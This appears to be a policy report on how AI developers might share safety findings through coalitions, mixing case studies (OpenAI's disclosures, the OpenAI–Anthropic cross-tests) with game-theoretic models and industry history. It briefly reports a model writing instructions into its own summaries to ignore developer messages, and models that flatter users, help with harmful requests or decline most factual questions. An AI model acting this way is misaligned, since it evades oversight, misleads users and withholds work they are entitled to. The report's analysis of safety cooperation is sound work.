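In September OpenAI introduced its own disclosure process. Any employee can flag a case of misalignment (a model doing something people did not intend), and technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases can take longer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. For simple cases this is much faster than SAFE's 30 days, and a small developer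 sees the report at the same time as Google. But OpenAI alone decides what to release, and it warned that its first six reports did not show how often such behaviour occurs.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on the market. The testers used the programming interfaces that the companies offer to outside developers, and each company relaxed some of its own external safeguards so that they would not block the tests. Neither gave the other its model weights.

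OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's message conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models on most of its tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users when it should not.

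The results are not a ranking, because each company used tests it had developed with its own models in mind and knew much better how to get its own models to perform well. The published results also left out OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5, which had been released on 7 August. Above all, the exercise covered only models that anyone could buy access to. It showed that two competitors could criticise each other's products in public, which has some value, but it did not test whether they would let each other examine a model before release.

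Wired reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that summer because it believed OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations and benchmarking. A company that needs a rival's permission to test its models may hesitate to publish the harshest findings, although both companies did publish unflattering ones.

### Why test results are harder to share than signs of an attack

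If Microsoft identifies accounts that a group of attackers uses, it can send the list to Amazon, which can search for those accounts the same afternoon. The list mostly describes the attackers, so it reveals little about Microsoft's own models except that someone attacked them.

An evaluation result, by contrast, shows how capable the company's own model is, and competition law may limit how much two rivals can tell each other about unreleased products. A score alone is of little use for safety. If Microsoft reported that its new model had completed 18 of 20 hacking tasks, Amazon would need to know which tasks Microsoft used, what tools the model had, how many attempts it got, and whether the safeguards were on. These details would make the result more useful, but they would also reveal more about how Microsoft works.

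Sharing the test itself can spoil it. If the questions leak into training data, later models may score well because they have seen the answers. For a test of dangerous biology, the questions and correct answers could also help someone cause harm. A stolen list of attackers' accounts would be a much smaller problem and would be out of date within weeks.

Companies sometimes reveal unflattering facts about models they have not released. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had inserted instructions into 27 of its own working summaries, including some to ignore messages from the developer. But the disclosure described the model's behaviour and revealed little to rivals about its capabilities. Developers may find it easier to start by sharing findings like this than by sharing scores.

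### Five ways to limit access

Under a rule of reciprocity, a company sees other members' findings only if it contributes its own. This protects the companies that do most of the work, and access to the findings may give others a reason to join. But contributions are hard to measure. If members must submit ten jailbreaks a year, a member can send ten old ones that everyone has already fixed. A small developer with two safety researchers may have nothing new to offer, even though its users need the warnings as much as anyone's. Reciprocity was simpler for OpenAI and Anthropic because each could see whether the other had run its tests and published the results.

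Tiered access gives different people different amounts of detail. Computer security teams use a colour scheme called the Traffic Light Protocol, which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. Red information is only for the individual recipients, amber may go to people in their organisations and their clients who need it, green may circulate in the wider security community, and clear information is public. Anthropic could mark the text of the virus jailbreak red and a general warning about the technique green. The small developer would then know that it might have a problem, but it could not test its model without the text. Tiers therefore work badly if the people who can fix a weakness don't get the details they need.

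Anonymous reports protect a company from embarrassment and perhaps from lawsuits. They work in aviation partly because many pilots fly similar aircraft. In the FMF, a member reading an anonymous report knows it came from one of five other companies, and the style of the model's answers or the tools it used may reveal which one. The Open Secure AI Alliance has far more members, but few of them train leading models, so a report about a new frontier model might be just as easy to trace. Removing enough detail to hide the source may also remove what engineers need to reproduce the failure.

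A trusted intermediary can see what competitors should not show each other. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for several developers. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, and it can test them in classified settings. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has also worked with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If these methods work, a developer might not have to reveal everything to the tester.

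A single leak from an intermediary could expose several companies' models. If the intermediary is a government body, companies may also worry about who else will see the results. Experts from across the US government can take part in CAISI's evaluations, which may reassure US officials more than it reassures a French or Chinese developer. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its brief that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange triggers a legal duty to report. This could soon matter in Australia, where the government wants companies to report incidents involving rogue agents to the affected organisation and to the country's signals intelligence agency, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). But such a duty would also bring in reports of incidents that companies would never have volunteered.

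Delaying publication gives defenders time to act before attackers learn of a weakness. This is common practice for software flaws, where the delay can end once the vendor releases a patch. AI failures often have no clear point at which they are fixed. Anthropic might train Claude to refuse one version of the virus jailbreak and find a week later that another version works. If publication has to wait for a complete fix, it may never happen. OpenAI's new process allows it to publish before it has solved the problem. That is reasonable when the finding is that a model hides its mistakes, but it would be reckless when the finding is a working jailbreak that gets dangerous biological information out of four companies' models.

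For the virus jailbreak, a combination of these methods would work better than any one alone. An intermediary could send the full text to every developer whose model is vulnerable, including those outside the coalition, and after a fixed period publish a description of the technique without the text. No existing coalition is known to offer this. The FMF's members-only rule excludes the small developer, and the SAFE draft might not cover this kind of jailbreak.

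### Who owns and publishes joint research

The FMF has not said whether the datasets on dual-use prompts that its members created together belong to the Forum, to the companies that supplied the prompts or to all six members. Ownership would matter if a member left and wanted to keep using the datasets, or if a university asked for a copy. The Forum plans to share some materials that would help other organisations but are too sensitive to publish. "Safety research" is one of the nine permitted uses, but that term doesn't specify whether a researcher at Meta may publish a paper based on Anthropic's jailbreaks.

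OpenAI and Anthropic avoided most of these problems because each used its own tests and wrote its own report, so they didn't have to agree on who owned a joint dataset or what a joint paper would say. Keeping work separate is harder when the research requires partners to combine their data. If a group of six then required everyone's consent to publish, any one company could block a paper that made its model look bad. Contracts between universities and companies often have a better arrangement, in which the company gets a month or two to ask for the removal of confidential details but can't veto the conclusions.

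People who work on AI safety disagree about whether companies should do safety research in private. One practical argument for it is that a company's lawyers and press officers may let a team share a worrying result with safety researchers at five competitors even if they would never let the team publish it. Some research is also dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed study of how models evade monitoring could help someone build a model that evades it better.

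Critics of closed research point out that outsiders can't check it, that academics and small developers can't build on it, and that companies can publish the reassuring results while keeping the others private. OpenAI accepted part of this argument in September when, ITPro reported, it wrote that outsiders should be able to check the evidence used to decide how AI development proceeds. The Open Secure AI Alliance similarly argues that defenders should be able to inspect and adapt security tools. Openness makes checking possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, asked how anyone would validate the code contributed to the alliance, since open-source projects depend largely on volunteers.

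Whether the public loses out when research is shared only within a coalition depends on what would have happened to it otherwise. If Anthropic would have published a new method for detecting deception in models but instead shows it only to the other FMF members, the public is worse off. If it would have kept the method to itself, five more companies benefit and the public loses nothing. Outsiders can't currently tell these cases apart. A coalition could make this easier by publishing the topic of each paper it withholds, the reason, and a date for reconsidering.

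## Why developers join, stay out or shut others out

A developer deciding whether to join a coalition compares what it would get as a member with what it would get outside. In an exclusive coalition, existing members also compare their current group with a larger one. Economists have studied both choices for decades, mostly in price cartels, research ventures and climate treaties. Their models leave out a great deal, but they explain why both choices depend so heavily on whether outsiders can read what the members find.

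### When a coalition holds together

The usual test comes from d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*. In their model, some of the firms in an industry form a cartel and cut their output to raise the price, while the others sell as much as they like at the higher price. All the firms are identical. Let M(k) be what each member earns in a cartel of k firms and O(k) what each outsider earns. The cartel is stable if two conditions hold:

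- No member gains by leaving: M(k) is at least O(k−1).
- No outsider gains by joining: O(k) is at least M(k+1).

Firms outside a cartel always earn more than its members, because they get the high price without cutting their own output. The economist George Stigler noticed the same problem with mergers in 1950, writing that a promoter gets from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". A cartel can still hold together, because a member that leaves pushes the price down, which reduces what it can earn outside. D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite.

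In the worked example, a cartel is stable only if it has three members, as long as the industry has at least four firms. Suppose the industry has six firms, and each would earn 100 without a cartel. With a cartel of three, each member earns 106.7 and each outsider 113.8. A member would earn 105.8 if it left, and an outsider would earn 112.5 if it joined, so neither gains by switching.

These conditions apply to open membership, where any outsider who wants to join can do so. Under exclusive membership, the members must also consent, which they will do only if the newcomer does not leave them worse off, meaning that M(k+1) is at least M(k). An exclusive coalition can therefore stop growing because nobody outside wants to join or because the members don't want anyone else. Finus and Rundshagen (2003) compared four kinds of exclusive membership that differed in how much unanimity they required,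 in *How the Rules of Coalition Formation Affect Stability of International Environmental Agreements*.

### Example A: free riding on published research

The numbers in this example are invented. Six identical developers can each do safety research that costs 3 and is worth 2 to every developer that can read it, including the one that did it. No developer would do the research alone, because it would lose 1. In a coalition of k members, each member gets 2k−3. If the members publish everything, each outsider gets 2k.

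| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets if findings are public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 | 9 | No outsiders |

When all six developers are members, each gets 9. A member that leaves can still read the other five developers' findings, so it gets 10. Leaving a coalition of five raises a member's payoff from 7 to 8, and members also gain by leaving coalitions of four or three. In a coalition of two, neither member gains by leaving, because the other would stop its research and the leaver would get nothing. No outsider would join the two, since its payoff would fall from 4 to 3. Only a coalition of two is therefore stable, and it gives the six developers a total of 18, compared with 54 if they had all joined.

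Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) studied free riding in climate treaties, where a country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts whether or not it signs. Barrett found that a treaty could attract many signatories mainly when cooperation achieved little more than countries would have achieved on their own. For AI, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that developers will do too little exploratory safety research, because they pay the costs upfront and much of the benefit goes to others. It also describes how governments could compel participation by requiring developers to insure themselves through a mutual company that they jointly own. All of them would then in effect be paying into a joint venture for safety research.

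A developer may also gain by announcing early that it will stay out. *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (Bloch, 1996) models firms that propose coalitions in turn. A coalition forms only if every invited firm accepts, and afterwards it can neither admit anyone nor break up. When Bloch applied this procedure to price cartels, firms stayed out until just enough remained to make a cartel worthwhile. With six firms that would each earn 1 without a cartel, the formula gives a cartel of five, whose members earn about 1.09 each while the outsider earns 5.44. If all six joined, each would earn 2.04. This strategy depends on committing to stay out, which AI developers mostly cannot do, because the others know that a company that refuses to join this year can apply next year.

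The result that only two developers cooperate also depends on how far ahead developers look. The conditions of d'Aspremont and colleagues assume that nobody else joins or leaves after a member leaves. Suppose instead that each developer in Example A expects others to follow. If one leaves the coalition of six, another gains by leaving too. The remaining four get 5 each, and none of them leaves, because the coalition would then shrink to two and the leaver would end up with 4. The first developer to leave the six would therefore end up with 8, less than the 9 it gets by staying, so it stays. All six can therefore stay together when research is published, but only if every developer is confident that its departure would lead to another.

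### Keeping the findings inside

James Buchanan's theory of clubs (1965) explains why people share the cost of something they can keep from others, such as a swimming pool. Each new member reduces what the others pay but makes the pool more crowded. The club should stop growing when the crowding outweighs the saving. Reading a safety finding doesn't use it up, so the club in Example A has no reason to stop before it includes everyone.

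Suppose the coalition now shows its findings only to members and nothing else changes. A developer that leaves gets nothing, so all six stay and get 9 each. If the coalition starts with two members, each outsider also gains by joining.

Some findings will probably leak through departing employees, customers or published papers. Let λ be the share of their value that reaches outsiders. A developer that leaves the six then gets 10λ, so the coalition holds as long as λ is no more than 0.9. Getting all six to join is harder, because a third developer will join a coalition of two only if λ is no more than 0.75. At 0.85, for example, a coalition of six would hold, but a coalition of two would not grow, because a third member would get 3 inside and 3.4 outside. When λ is above 0.75 but no more than 0.9, several developers would need to join at once.

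A coalition can also choose λ by delaying publication. If it released each finding after six months, when other developers could get only half the original value from it, λ would be 0.5 and all six developers would still join. So the members-only rule doesn't have to be permanent to prevent free riding. A delay harms outsiders less than permanent secrecy, although six months could still be a long time to wait for information about a dangerous jailbreak.

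Climate researchers have studied the same remedy. *Impact of social externalities on the formation of an international environmental agreement* describes proposals to reserve trade or research agreements for countries that sign a climate treaty, and cites work in which such benefits enlarged the coalition. An AI coalition can reserve benefits for members more easily because it can withhold jailbreak reports from developers that refuse to join, whereas a stable climate benefits even countries that refuse to sign.

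The example includes only six developers, and all of them are free to join. A university that wants to check the research, or a small developer that doesn't meet the admission rule, loses the benefit of publication and can't get it back by joining.

### Example B: when members prefer a smaller group

Example A has no rivalry, so members always welcome another developer. Example B, also invented, adds it. Six developers can pool their safety findings, and a member of a pool of k gets

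6(k−1) − (k−1)² − d(6−k).

The first term gives each member 6 for every partner. This gain might come from joint testing, shared information and pooled resources, which Felstead (2025) considers as benefits of cooperation in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The second term is the loss from helping competitors, which rises faster as the pool grows. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies one such loss for rival countries, which is that safety work can also improve a system's capabilities, and a rival may gain more from it. In the last term, d is the harm that each developer outside the pool does to each member, for example by causing an accident that damages trust in the whole industry.

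| Pool size | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | −3 | −7 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When outsiders do no harm, each member's payoff is highest in a pool of four, where it is 9, so an exclusive pool stops at four members. Under open entry, a fifth developer joins for a payoff of 8 and a sixth for a payoff of 5, because each would get nothing on its own. Existing members lose from each entry but cannot prevent it.

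Each existing member loses 1 when a fifth developer joins and 3 when a sixth joins, but admitting a developer also ends the harm, d, that it did to them from outside. Members therefore admit the fifth once d reaches 1 and the sixth once d reaches 3, assuming they accept a newcomer that leaves them no worse off.

Yi (1998), in *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, found a similar pattern in ventures that lower their members' costs. A single industry-wide venture was the stable outcome when outside firms could join freely, but typically not when members could restrict entry, partly because the members of a large venture wanted to keep their rivals' costs high. Without the industry-wide venture, which was the best one for society, some efficiency gains were lost.

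In Example B, the developers do better in total with a smaller pool than with the largest one. With d at zero, six members get 30 in total, while four members and two isolated outsiders get 36. These totals don't include the effects on people who use the outsiders' models. If those users benefit a great deal when the last two developers receive safety findings, open entry may still be better overall.

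The two outsiders can also form their own pool, which gives each of them 5 when d is zero. If all six developers followed Bloch's procedure, the first would invite three others, and the last two would form a rival pool. The total would be 46, less than the 48 from two pools of three. Bloch (1995), in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, likewise found that competing firms formed associations of unequal size and that the result was inefficient. Whether the two pools would later merge has to be calculated separately, since the larger pool's members have more to lose.

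### How the two rules interact

In these examples, more developers join when the coalition shares data only with members, and fewer join when it restricts entry. A coalition that wants every developer to take part would therefore do best to admit any that meets its conditions and share its findings only with members.

Other models support the second half of this advice less firmly. *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2009) found that when outsiders benefit from a coalition, agreements are easier to sustain under exclusive than open membership, and that more demanding consent rules also help. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* reports that when spillovers are high, exclusive membership leads to more concentrated coalitions and more research, but that a coalition of all the firms was rare under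 either rule.

Example A suggests a way a stricter rule could help. If the six developers agreed not to do the research unless all of them took part, each would know that refusing meant getting nothing instead of 9, so all six would join even if they published everything. But if one refused, the other five would still gain by going ahead without it, so a developer considering refusal may not believe the threat to cancel the research.

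The disagreement is mostly about what happens to outsiders. If they can enjoy the benefits anyway, it is hard to persuade developers to join, and a rule that makes each developer's consent matter can help. If outsiders get nothing, or end up at a disadvantage, the main problem is getting in. The FMF's public reports resemble the first case. Its private information-sharing channel resembles the second, so the argument for open entry is stronger there.

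### Harm from developers outside

Nobody has measured d for AI developers, but it would be very large if one company's failure could destroy all of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models that possibility. In the model, labs choose how fast to develop AI during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, and each lab takes account of only part of the danger it adds. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if three labs race and 6% if one rule on speed binds them all. These figures are illustrative and based partly on another group's assumptions, so they aren't estimates of the real risk.

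In Example B, a danger of this kind would raise d well above 3, and the members would admit everyone. But this assumes that a developer stops being dangerous when it joins. If membership removed only half the harm, the members would admit the fifth developer only if d were at least 2, and the sixth only if d were at least 6. Members have less reason to let others in if they doubt that their coalition makes developers safer.

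Gan's results also give some support to excluding developers, since labs in the model race harder when there are more of them. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Exclusion could therefore make everyone safer in the model if it kept a developer from reaching the frontier. But withholding jailbreak warnings from a company leaves it free to train powerful models and makes those models easier to attack.

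In this model, a coalition that shared safety research would reduce the risk, but part of the gain would be lost because labs respond to greater safety by going faster. When each month of safety research produces 25% more knowledge, the risk falls from 75% to 63% if labs keep their original speed. But labs shift more computing power to capability research, so the risk falls only to 66%.

In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the speed that a common rule would set. In Example A, publication also weakens the incentive to do research, but there it is safety research, which everyone wants more of. A coalition therefore has a reason to set different data-access rules for safety and capability findings. Full publication of capability research is only a theoretical benchmark, however. Gan points out that real labs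 publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish.

### Why competitors might share security information

In the examples, the value of a finding is fixed, but companies also care how customers react. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two competing firms. Each first decides how much to spend on security and how much of its security information to share, from none to all. Both then set their prices.

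A firm that shares information about its breaches may lose customers to its competitor if the news leaks. But sharing also lets each firm avoid spending on technology that failed elsewhere, and customers who know that the firms cooperate may trust both of them more. Under these assumptions, the firms share some information but never all of it. Sharing and spending reinforce each other, so when one firm does more of either, the other does more of both.

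In the model, firms also share more when they are larger and when their products are closer substitutes. Close competitors share more, even though they have more to fear from each other, because a firm that shares information strengthens demand for its competitor's product. The competitor can then raise its price, which relieves the pressure on the first firm to cut its own. Part of the firms' gain therefore comes from customers who pay more. The model also predicts more sharing when firms join one after another than when they decide at the same time, again partly because they compete less on price.

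The FMF fits some of these predictions, since its members are large and sell similar products. But this is weak evidence for the model, because large companies also have more safety staff and more incidents to report. The model also depends heavily on its assumption about customers. If news of shared jailbreaks made people trust all chatbots less, the two firms would share nothing. In an earlier model by Gordon and colleagues, which Gal-Or and Ghose discuss, sharing could reduce security spending because each firm relied on what the other had learned. If AI developers responded the same way, they would have smaller internal safety teams after joining a coalition. Outsiders could check for this if companies published their safety budgets.

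### Unequal developers

Real developers differ in size and knowledge. Suppose one developer in the members-only version of Example A is so far ahead that it learns little from the others. Its own research still costs 3 and is worth 2 to it. It stays as long as each of the other five findings is worth at least 0.2 to it, a tenth of their value to everyone else. If they are worth only 0.1 each, it loses 0.5 as a member, so it leaves. Each of the others then loses 2. They could persuade it to stay by each paying it slightly more than 0.1, perhaps by lowering its fee, and all would be better off.

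Competition can make such a developer leave even when membership helps it. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme, 1998) gives an example with four firms, all free to join any association. Each firm's production cost falls by 1, 3, 5 or 6, depending on the firm, for every member of its association. If the three firms that benefit most form an association, the fourth could cut its own cost by 3 by joining. But joining would also cut its competitors' costs by 14 in total, so it stays out. If the second firm's cost fell by 2 per member instead of 3, no arrangement would be stable, because some firm would always want to move.

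When firms are identical, by contrast, open membership leads all of them into one coalition. Belleflamme notes that Bloch had shown this, as had Yi in *Stable coalition structures with externalities* (1997). Open membership therefore doesn't guarantee that every firm will join once some benefit more than others. A leading AI developer might stay out of an open alliance because its rivals would learn more than it would. That could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic were missing from the Open Secure AI Alliance, but neither company is known to have given this reason.

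Firms may also prefer different kinds of coalition. In a version of Belleflamme's model where two associations can form, the members of each like it more than any non-member does whenever both exist. Developers of open and closed models might similarly join separate bodies. But firms in Belleflamme's model can join only one association, whereas Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the FMF and the Open Secure AI Alliance.

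When outsiders are unequal, the members of an exclusive coalition also have to choose which ones to admit. Suppose a pool of four in Example B faces a powerful, careless developer with a d of 4 and a small, careful one with a d of 0.5. Each member gets 7.5 if the pool admits only the careless developer, 5 if it admits both, 4.5 if it admits neither, and 4 if it admits only the careful one. So the pool admits only the careless developer. The FMF's safety criterion works against this choice, because it requires a careless developer to improve before joining. This protects the members' trust in each other but keeps out the companies that most need the coalition's help.

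### Secret defection

Sharing data only with members stops outsiders from free riding, but it doesn't stop members. In Example A, a member could secretly do no research and still read the other five findings. It would save 3 and lose the 2 that its own finding was worth to it, so it would get 10 instead of 9. If every member did this, the coalition would have no findings to share.

The threat of expulsion can prevent cheating. If a member caught cheating lost access for a year, it would lose 9, so it wouldn't gain on average by cheating if the chance of being caught was at least one in nine. The threat works only because the findings are private. If the coalition published everything, an expelled member could keep reading the others' work.

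Cheating is harder to detect when members promise to slow down or stop a dangerous project. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms developing a risky technology. When the danger is high enough relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop, but only if its rivals stop too. If the firms can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that another will stop first. A smaller group makes violations easier to see, according to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), but its members still have to pay to set up and verify each agreement. Easier detection is a reason to keep groups small for agreements about speed, but it matters less for sharing jailbreaks, since a recipient can test whether a jailbreak works.

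Being able to see each other isn't enough to keep firms from racing if they consider the danger small. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each pause or race at any moment. If the firms start level and the hazard is low, no equilibrium in the model keeps both at a safe pace permanently. Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

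A coalition can also reduce what members gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable agreements between two states are those that give the first defector the smallest advantage. For a coalition of developers, this favours sharing information that helps with defence and soon goes out of date, such as a list of attackers' accounts. A member that left with a competitor's unpublished training methods could benefit for years.

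### False reports

A member can also contribute something worthless or misleading. Suppose that in Example A each false report spares its sender the research and makes every other member waste work worth 1. One false reporter among the six reduces each honest member's payoff from 9 to 6, and three reduce it to zero, leaving honest members no reason to stay. False reporters do better than honest members in each case, so the coalition could lose its best contributors first.

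Expelling the only false reporter would raise each honest member's payoff from 6 to 7. Having someone check the reports would therefore be worth up to 5 in total to the five honest members, and up to 15 if checking persuaded the false reporter to do real research instead. Checking a jailbreak is fairly easy because an engineer can run it. Checking a claim that a model showed no dangerous behaviour during a private test is much harder, because other members would need access to the model.

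A developer might also exaggerate a danger so that its competitors delay their next models. In Gan's scenario, each month of lead raises a lab's odds of winning the main commercial prize by about 8% relative to each rival, so even a short delay could be worth causing. But heavy penalties for false alarms would delay real warnings, because researchers often can't be sure early on whether a strange result is dangerous. A company that feared punishment for being wrong would wait until it was certain, which might be too late.

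## What closed membership did in earlier industries

The examples of six developers used invented payoffs, but real figures exist for the research budgets, patents and membership of older coalitions. Researchers have rarely used these figures to study exclusion directly. Some of the best data come from a group of American chip makers.

### SEMATECH and its members' research budgets

In 1987, 14 American semiconductor companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH to improve how they made chips. Japanese producers had been taking their market share, and the US government paid almost half of the consortium's annual budget of about $200 million. Only US-owned firms could join. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that SEMATECH turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988. But members could still form joint ventures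 with foreign companies, so the rule probably didn't keep all the knowledge within American companies.

Members paid 1% of their chip sales each year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These fees were much harder on small firms.

| Annual chip sales | Dues | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | 5% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | $15 million | 0.3% |

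Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers, who would have had to spend a year or more at SEMATECH's site in Texas. Lower dues would have solved only the first problem. Members had lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, and several executives said that its technology spread most easily through personal contact.

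SEMATECH also restricted what outsiders could get. An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Members had exclusive use of SEMATECH's own knowledge for two years, after which other US firms could license it cheaply. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly to the one-year rule, and SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991. It dropped the exclusive licences too, but members could still get new equipment six to nine months before anyone else.

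In January 1992, LSI Logic and Micron announced that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. The timing fits the theory that members leave when outsiders can enjoy the same benefits. But the three firms said they left because SEMATECH was giving money to equipment makers instead of developing processes for more advanced chips. Its spending on projects with equipment makers had risen from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years. The two explanations overlap, because outsiders can eventually buy the better equipment too.

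Irwin and Klenow studied how membership affected a firm's total research spending. Members might spend more, because the consortium committed them to research that helped the whole industry and that each would otherwise have left to others. Or they might spend less, because they no longer had to repeat each other's experiments. Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 US chip firms from 1970 to 1993 to compare research spending, as a share of sales, between members and non-members. They adjusted for each firm's usual level, its spending the year before, its age and the state of the industry.

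Members spent 10.5% of sales on research before 1988 and 11.4% afterwards, while non-members raised their spending from 7.4% to 11.3%. After the adjustments, membership appeared to reduce research spending by 1 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. Irwin and Klenow put the reduction at about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending, which supports the idea that members avoided duplicate work. Members' profits also rose relative to those of non-members, but the results for investment and productivity were inconclusive.

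The sample included only six of SEMATECH's 14 original members, and firms had not joined at random. The comparison also measures only the difference between members and outsiders. If SEMATECH had pushed outsiders to spend more to keep up, the figures would look much the same. So the study can't establish whether exclusion harmed the firms left out.

*SEMATECH Revisited*, published by the US National Academies, describes the effect on spending as small and only marginally significant. "Marginally" seems too weak, since seven of the eight main estimates are more than two and a half times their standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty. But with only six member firms, those standard errors may understate the real uncertainty. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 companies directly. Only five replied. Three said membership had not changed their research spending, and two said it had let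 them spend less.

An AI developer might cut its safety budget after joining a coalition because it no longer repeats other members' tests, or because it simply relies on their work. To tell which, an outside tester would need to measure results, for example by checking how many known jailbreaks still worked on the developer's models a month after the coalition circulated them.

### The sewing-machine patent pool

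Members of a patent pool use a set of patents as if they owned them jointly, and license them as a package to other firms. The first patent pool in US history was the Sewing Machine Combination of 1856 to 1877, which included Singer and a few other owners of the most important patents. A manufacturer outside the pool could still use the technology, but it had to buy a licence from its competitors.

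Many economists expected patent pools to encourage innovation, partly because members no longer had to fear lawsuits from each other. Lampe and Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, tested this by tracking innovation in sewing machines over the life of that industry's pool. The pool appeared to discourage both patenting and innovation, especially among its members. Because firms that have stopped suing each other may file fewer patents without inventing any less, Lampe and Moser also looked at how many stitches a machine could sew per minute, which pointed to the same slowdown.

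*Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2011) examined firms that had recently entered the industry. Theory predicted that a pool would encourage research on its own technology at the expense of substitutes. The paper found signs of the opposite, as outsiders apparently turned away from the pool's technology towards substitutes. An outsider that improved the pool's design would still have had to pay its rivals for permission to use that design.

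The evidence from this pool is not conclusive on its own, since the American Civil War took place during the pool's life and progress may also have slowed because the basic design was mature. A later study by the same researchers makes coincidence less likely. It covered 20 US industries in the 1930s and found that patenting fell by 16% after a pool formed, according to Written Description's *Lampe Moser on Patent Pools* (2012). But neither study separates the effect of excluding outsiders from the effect of reduced competition among members.

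The result for members suggests a risk for AI coalitions. A developer that must share every new safety method with its closest rivals gains no lead over them by inventing one, so it may invest less in new methods. The result for outsiders applies less well. The Frontier Model Forum can withhold a safeguard from a small developer, but it can't stop that developer from inventing and using the same safeguard itself. A standards body such as SAFA could have more influence over outsiders if customers or governments required its approval. Developers outside it might then focus on passing its tests, even if they thought other safety work was more useful.

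### Predicting which Unix alliance firms would join

In 1988 the computer industry was divided over which version of the Unix operating system should become the standard. AT&T and Sun backed a group called Unix International, while IBM, Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard backed the Open Software Foundation. Axelrod and colleagues (1995), in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, tried to work out from a simple theory which side each of nine companies would join.

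"Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances" (1995) models how nine computer companies split between two alliances backing rival Unix standards in 1988. It assumes that a company prefers a larger alliance, because its standard is more likely to win, but dislikes having rivals in it, especially close ones. The model predicts divisions in which no single company would gain by switching, a condition similar to the stability test for cartels. Two divisions met this condition, and one of them placed every company correctly except IBM.

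This result is good but not overwhelming. Nine companies can be divided between two alliances in 256 ways, and ten of those put at most one company on the wrong side. Since the theory produced two answers, it is fair to compare it with two random guesses, at least one of which would do this well or better about 8% of the time. The researchers also knew what had happened when they built the model, and the theory gave no way to choose between its two answers.

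In the model, each company chose its side freely, so it explains why companies stay out of a coalition better than why coalitions refuse them. If the same logic applies to AI, a developer might avoid a coalition simply because its closest competitor is already a member. AI developers have not behaved that way so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete about as closely as any companies in the industry, yet all three belong to the FMF and are planning SAFA together. They may see less conflict in exchanging warnings about attackers than the Unix companies saw in agreeing on the product they all sold.

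### Industry centres for cyber-threat information

Since the late 1990s, the US government has encouraged companies in banking, electricity and other industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which collect and circulate warnings about cyberattacks. Gal-Or and Ghose had these centres in mind when they modelled how much two competing firms would share.

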